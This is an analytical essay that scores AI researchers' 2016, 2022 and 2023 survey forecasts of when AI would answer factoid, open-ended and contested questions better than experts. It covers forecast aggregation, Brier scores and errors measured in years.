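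Under the lenient reading, the best-supported date is November 2023, twelve months before Asai and colleagues reported OpenScholar's results. They used 108 questions, fewer than the 200 the test requires, and the longer answers may have shown the judges which were the machine's. But the margin was wide, and the questions were much harder than everyday ones. Accepting WebGPT's contractors as competent writers would move the date back to December 2020, but that seems too generous because the contractors weren't specialists and the judges didn't check whether the answers were true. A tester who gives more weight to the headache specialists could wait for OpenAI's June 2026 comparison, which would put the date at June 2025.

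There is less evidence for the milestone on questions without a definite answer. None of these studies had specialists grade contested questions across many fields, so this milestone has no defensible date under the strict reading either. The lenient test requires informed readers to rate three in four answers good. OpenScholar's judges found 80% of its answers useful, and questions about recent research often have no settled answer, so November 2023 is again the earliest defensible date. The support for that date is weak because a useful answer isn't necessarily balanced and the judges saw answers in pairs.

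The news study suggests a later date. The four assistants had significant problems in 45% of their answers, so they would have failed in 2025, but they would have passed if only major accuracy errors counted. A tester who requires direct evidence of balance would not assign this milestone a date even by that more lenient standard.

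## The forecasts and how to score them

The 2016 panel expected the factoid milestone first and the other two a few years later. The 2022 panel kept that order but gave later dates for all three. Grace and colleagues published the 2016 aggregate medians, which combine everyone's answers. Levermore (2023), who graded the 2016 forecasts for the research group Rethink Priorities, lists the median number of years that respondents gave for each probability. The 2022 dates come from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a June 2023 magazine article that graded both rounds. The last column, from Grace and colleagues' paper on the later surveys, shows how much closer the 2023 panel thought each milestone was.

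| Milestone | 2016 aggregate median (answers) | 2016 years to a 10 / 50 / 90% chance | 2022 median date | Fall in years to a 50% chance, 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid | 7.2 years (46) | 3 / 5 / 10 | 2026.5 | 1.60 (p = 0.16) |
| Open-ended | 9.8 years (38) | 5 / 10 / 15 | 2027 | 2.25 (p = 0.04) |
| No definite answer | 10 years (47) | 4 / 10 / 17.5 | 2032 | 5.00 (p = 0.03) |

Grace and colleagues plot the 2023 forecast dates for individual tasks but don't print the numbers. Their charts show all three milestones among the 33 of 39 tasks with at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, so all three dates fall before late 2033. Factoid questions come fourth in the chart's order, open-ended questions eighth and questions without a definite answer twelfth.

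The 2023 task forecasts appear to be the latest published. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* described the 2024 survey's results as "coming soon".

### How the survey combines the answers

Each respondent sees one of two framings. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents estimate how many years it will be until a task has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years framing, they estimate how likely the task is to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

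The two framings often produce inconsistent answers. Levermore gives the example of composing a top-40 hit. In 2016, respondents asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance gave a median of 10, while those asked for the chance within 10 years gave a median of only 27.5%. Grace and colleagues report that the fixed-years framing produces systematically later predictions, although Levermore checked ten tasks and found later forecasts for only five.

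To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues first turn each person's three points into a curve showing how the probability rises over time. They use the gamma distribution, which suits waiting times because it starts at zero and can have a long tail. Its cumulative curve is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx,

where *t* is the number of years from the survey, *k* sets the curve's shape, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 1. For each respondent, a computer finds the *k* and θ that bring the curve closest to the three points. The aggregate forecast for any year is the average height of all the curves in that year, and the aggregate median is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

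The aggregate median can differ from the median respondent's date. Suppose three people give probabilities of 80%, 50% and 5% that a milestone will be reached within five years. The middle person's median date is five years away, but the average probability by then is 45%, so the aggregate median comes later.

For the 2016 factoid forecast, Alexander takes the median answer from the fixed-probabilities framing, which is 5 years, or 2021. Grace and colleagues average the curves from both framings, which gives 7.2 years, or 2023. The methods barely differ for the other two milestones (10 years against 9.8 for one, and 10 years by both for the other).

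Neither figure is definitive. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. The aggregate has the advantage of using every answer, while the simple medians probably rest on only about 20 people per milestone, because about half of the respondents saw each framing.

### Closer, but not clearly earlier

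The falls in the forecasts between 2022 and 2023 are measured in years from each survey, not in calendar years. Respondents said how many years it would be before AI could do a task, and Grace and colleagues converted any dates they entered, such as 2033, into a number of years.

The surveys took place about 14 months apart, so a panel that still expected the same date would give an answer about 1.2 years shorter. After subtracting this, the expected dates moved earlier by about 0.4 years for factoids, 1.1 for open-ended questions and 3.8 for questions without a definite answer. The same subtraction turns the published confidence intervals into −2.3 to 3.1 years, −1.0 to 3.2 years and −0.1 to 7.7 years. All three include zero, so the evidence that the panel expected earlier dates is weaker than the p-values suggest.

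The comparison uses trimmed means, which leave out the highest and lowest answers. Trimming is sensible because Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years in 2023. The comparison covers only the fixed-probabilities framing. In the aggregate forecasts, which use both framings, the dates for all three milestones moved earlier.

The 2023 survey also invited authors from four more publication venues, but this probably explains little of the change. Their forecasts for these milestones differed by less than 0.2 years from those of authors at the original two conferences.

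### Two published gradings

Levermore marked all three milestones as met by February 2023, along with seven of the survey's other 29 tasks. A task counted only if a system had publicly accomplished it. To allow for the year of building time, Levermore compared outcomes 6.5 years after the survey with the probabilities respondents gave for 5.5 years.

The panel's Brier score over all 32 tasks was 0.21. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, which suggests that respondents had some idea which tasks would come first. But a forecaster who gave every task a 31% chance, the share that Levermore marked as met, would also have scored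 0.21. The panel's score therefore isn't especially impressive, although nobody could have known that share in 2016.

Alexander dated all three milestones to 2022. The article calls the grading "hard and subjective" and says judges ruled that ChatGPT met five new milestones. The five must include these three, because the forecasts the article lists for the five match the three milestones' 2022 dates. The article reports the judges' verdicts but no test comparing ChatGPT with experts.

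Commenters on the forum version of Levermore's post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, questioned some of the verdicts, but not those on question answering. They debated whether ChatGPT could write a high-school history essay that would get high marks. The panel's score was then 0.19, and Levermore calculated that changing this verdict would worsen it to 0.21. Levermore kept the verdict but later changed two others, on the game StarCraft and on explaining moves in computer games, which also brought the score to 0.21.

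ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022 without web access, so it didn't meet the condition that a system find its answers on the internet. This counts against 2022 as the date the first two milestones were achieved. It matters less for whether they were feasible then, because OpenAI had built WebGPT a year earlier and could presumably have connected ChatGPT's model to a browser within months.

It is harder to show that such a system would have given better answers than an expert. WebGPT had only slightly outperformed generalists. A newer model with a browser might have done better, but the judges' ruling doesn't establish that. Dating the first two milestones to 2022 therefore means guessing how an untested system would have performed.

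Neither problem affects the no-definite-answer milestone, but whether ChatGPT met it depends on how good an answer has to be.

### Brier scores for the three milestones

Levermore's method rounds each probability down to the last one that respondents had reached. After 5.5 years, the factoid forecast had passed its 50% point and the other two had passed only their 10% points. If all three milestones were feasible by then, the score is

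((1 − 0.5)² + (1 − 0.1)² + (1 − 0.1)²) / 3 = 0.62.

If none was, it is (0.5² + 0.1² + 0.1²) / 3 = 0.09.

Drawing straight lines between the points gives more realistic probabilities. For example, the no-definite-answer forecast rises from 10% at 4 years to 50% at 10 years, so it is 20% at 5.5 years. A check at 10 years avoids the problem, because respondents gave an exact probability for that date on all three milestones.

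| Time after the 2016 survey | Factoid | Open-ended | No definite answer | Score if all are true | Score if all are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 years, rounded down | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| 5.5 years, straight lines | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| 10 years, as stated | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.44 |

By Levermore's verdicts, the panel did much worse on these milestones than on the survey as a whole. It gave low probabilities to two milestones that Levermore says had been reached. Marking those two false would improve the 32-task score from 0.21 to 0.16. Changing the factoid verdict would make no difference, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

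The lenient tests in the earlier sections give a very different result. Their earliest defensible dates are September 2024 for factoids and November 2023 for the other two milestones, well after the 5.5-year mark in late 2021. The panel was therefore right to give low probabilities for that mark, and its score is 0.09 or 0.12. By mid-2026, ten years after the survey, all three milestones count as met under the lenient tests, and the score is 0.17.

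Under the strict reading, no system has publicly passed any of the three tests. The ten-year score is then 0.44, worse than forecasting 50% each time, mostly because the panel gave the factoid milestone a 90% chance.

### Errors in years

A Brier score depends on when the forecast is checked, so the table below also measures the error in years. It counts forecasts from the middle of each survey period, 31 May 2016 and 8 July 2022. "Early" means the panel's date came before the milestone, and "late" means it came after.

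| Milestone and assumed date | 2016 simple median | 2016 aggregate median | 2022 simple median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid, November 2022 | 1.5 years early | 0.7 late | 4.1 late |
| Factoid, September 2024 | 3.3 early | 1.1 early | 2.3 late |
| Open-ended, November 2022 | 3.5 late | 3.3 late | 4.6 late |
| Open-ended, November 2023 | 2.5 late | 2.3 late | 3.6 late |
| No definite answer, November 2022 | 3.5 late | 3.5 late | 9.6 late |
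| No definite answer, November 2023 | 2.5 late | 2.5 late | 8.6 late |

With ChatGPT's launch as the date the milestones were met, the 2016 aggregate forecasts miss by an average of 2.5 years and the 2022 forecasts by about 6. With the later dates, the averages are about 2 and 5 years. The 2016 panel was closer overall, even though it made its forecasts six years earlier. The 2022 median is closer than the simple 2016 median only for the factoid milestone, when that milestone is dated to September 2024.

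Alexander's grading implies an even larger error for the 2022 panel. The article gives three months, the time until ChatGPT's release, as the right answer to the 2022 questions. But if ChatGPT met the milestones, a leading lab needed less than a year to build a system that did so, which means the tasks were already feasible when the survey went out and the right answer was zero.

The strict reading, under which all three milestones remain unmet in December 2026, could reverse this ranking. On that reading, the 2016 panel's simple median for factoids is at least 5.5 years early, and its dates for the other two milestones are at least six months early. The 2022 panel's dates, counted from the middle of the survey period, are all still to come, in January 2027, July 2027 and July 2032.

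### The same distance from a later year

Alexander suggests that respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a problem of a given difficulty, whatever the current year is. This resembles Platt's Law, Charles Platt's observation that forecasters always seem to put transformative AI about 30 years away. Suppose people always say that a fairly hard task will take six years, and it becomes possible in 2023. Those who answered in 2016 look very accurate and those who answered in 2022 look foolish, though both groups reasoned the same way.

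For two of the three milestones, the median forecast stayed about the same number of years away. The distance for factoids was 5 years in 2016 and 4.5 in 2022, and for questions without a definite answer it was 10 years both times. For open-ended questions, it fell from 10 years to 5, so the expected date moved by only one year. Across all 32 tasks, the median date slipped by three years over the six years between surveys, halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same distance.

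The 2022 panel also gave future dates for tasks that AI had already accomplished. Its median date for the survey's poker milestone was 2027, but Alexander's three judges agreed that a program called Pluribus had met it in 2019 by beating leading professionals. Respondents may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something already done. Alexander replies that they placed the tasks ChatGPT accomplished a few months after the survey similarly far in the future, and those weren't trick questions.

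The 2023 results, published after Alexander's article, further test whether respondents always give the same distance. If they do, the distances should have barely changed between 2022 and 2023. The fall for factoids is consistent with that (p = 0.16), but the falls for open-ended questions and questions without a definite answer are harder to explain as chance (p = 0.04 and 0.03). ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, so researchers probably do revise their distances after a widely noticed advance, though they may be slower to do so after less visible progress.

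The 2022 dates have other possible explanations. By 2022, many researchers had seen language models confidently state false things, and they may have interpreted "better than an expert" more strictly than the 2016 panel did. The two panels were also mostly different people, since only about 45 of the 2022 respondents had taken part in 2016. The surveys therefore can't show whether individual researchers kept forecasting the same number of years ahead.

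### Three questions, but little more than one test

Better language models and better search help with all three milestones, so a panel that misjudged one would probably misjudge the others too. If the errors on *n* forecasts have a pairwise correlation of ρ, their average is about as informative as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. For three forecasts and an illustrative correlation of 0.8, that is 3 / 2.6, or about 1.2.

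The same problem makes it hard to judge how surprising Levermore's verdicts are. If the milestones were independent, the rounded probabilities would imply a 0.5% chance that all three would be feasible after 5.5 years (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1). If a single advance would achieve all three, the chance could be as high as 10%. The survey didn't ask respondents how the tasks were connected, so we can't tell how unlikely they thought this outcome was.
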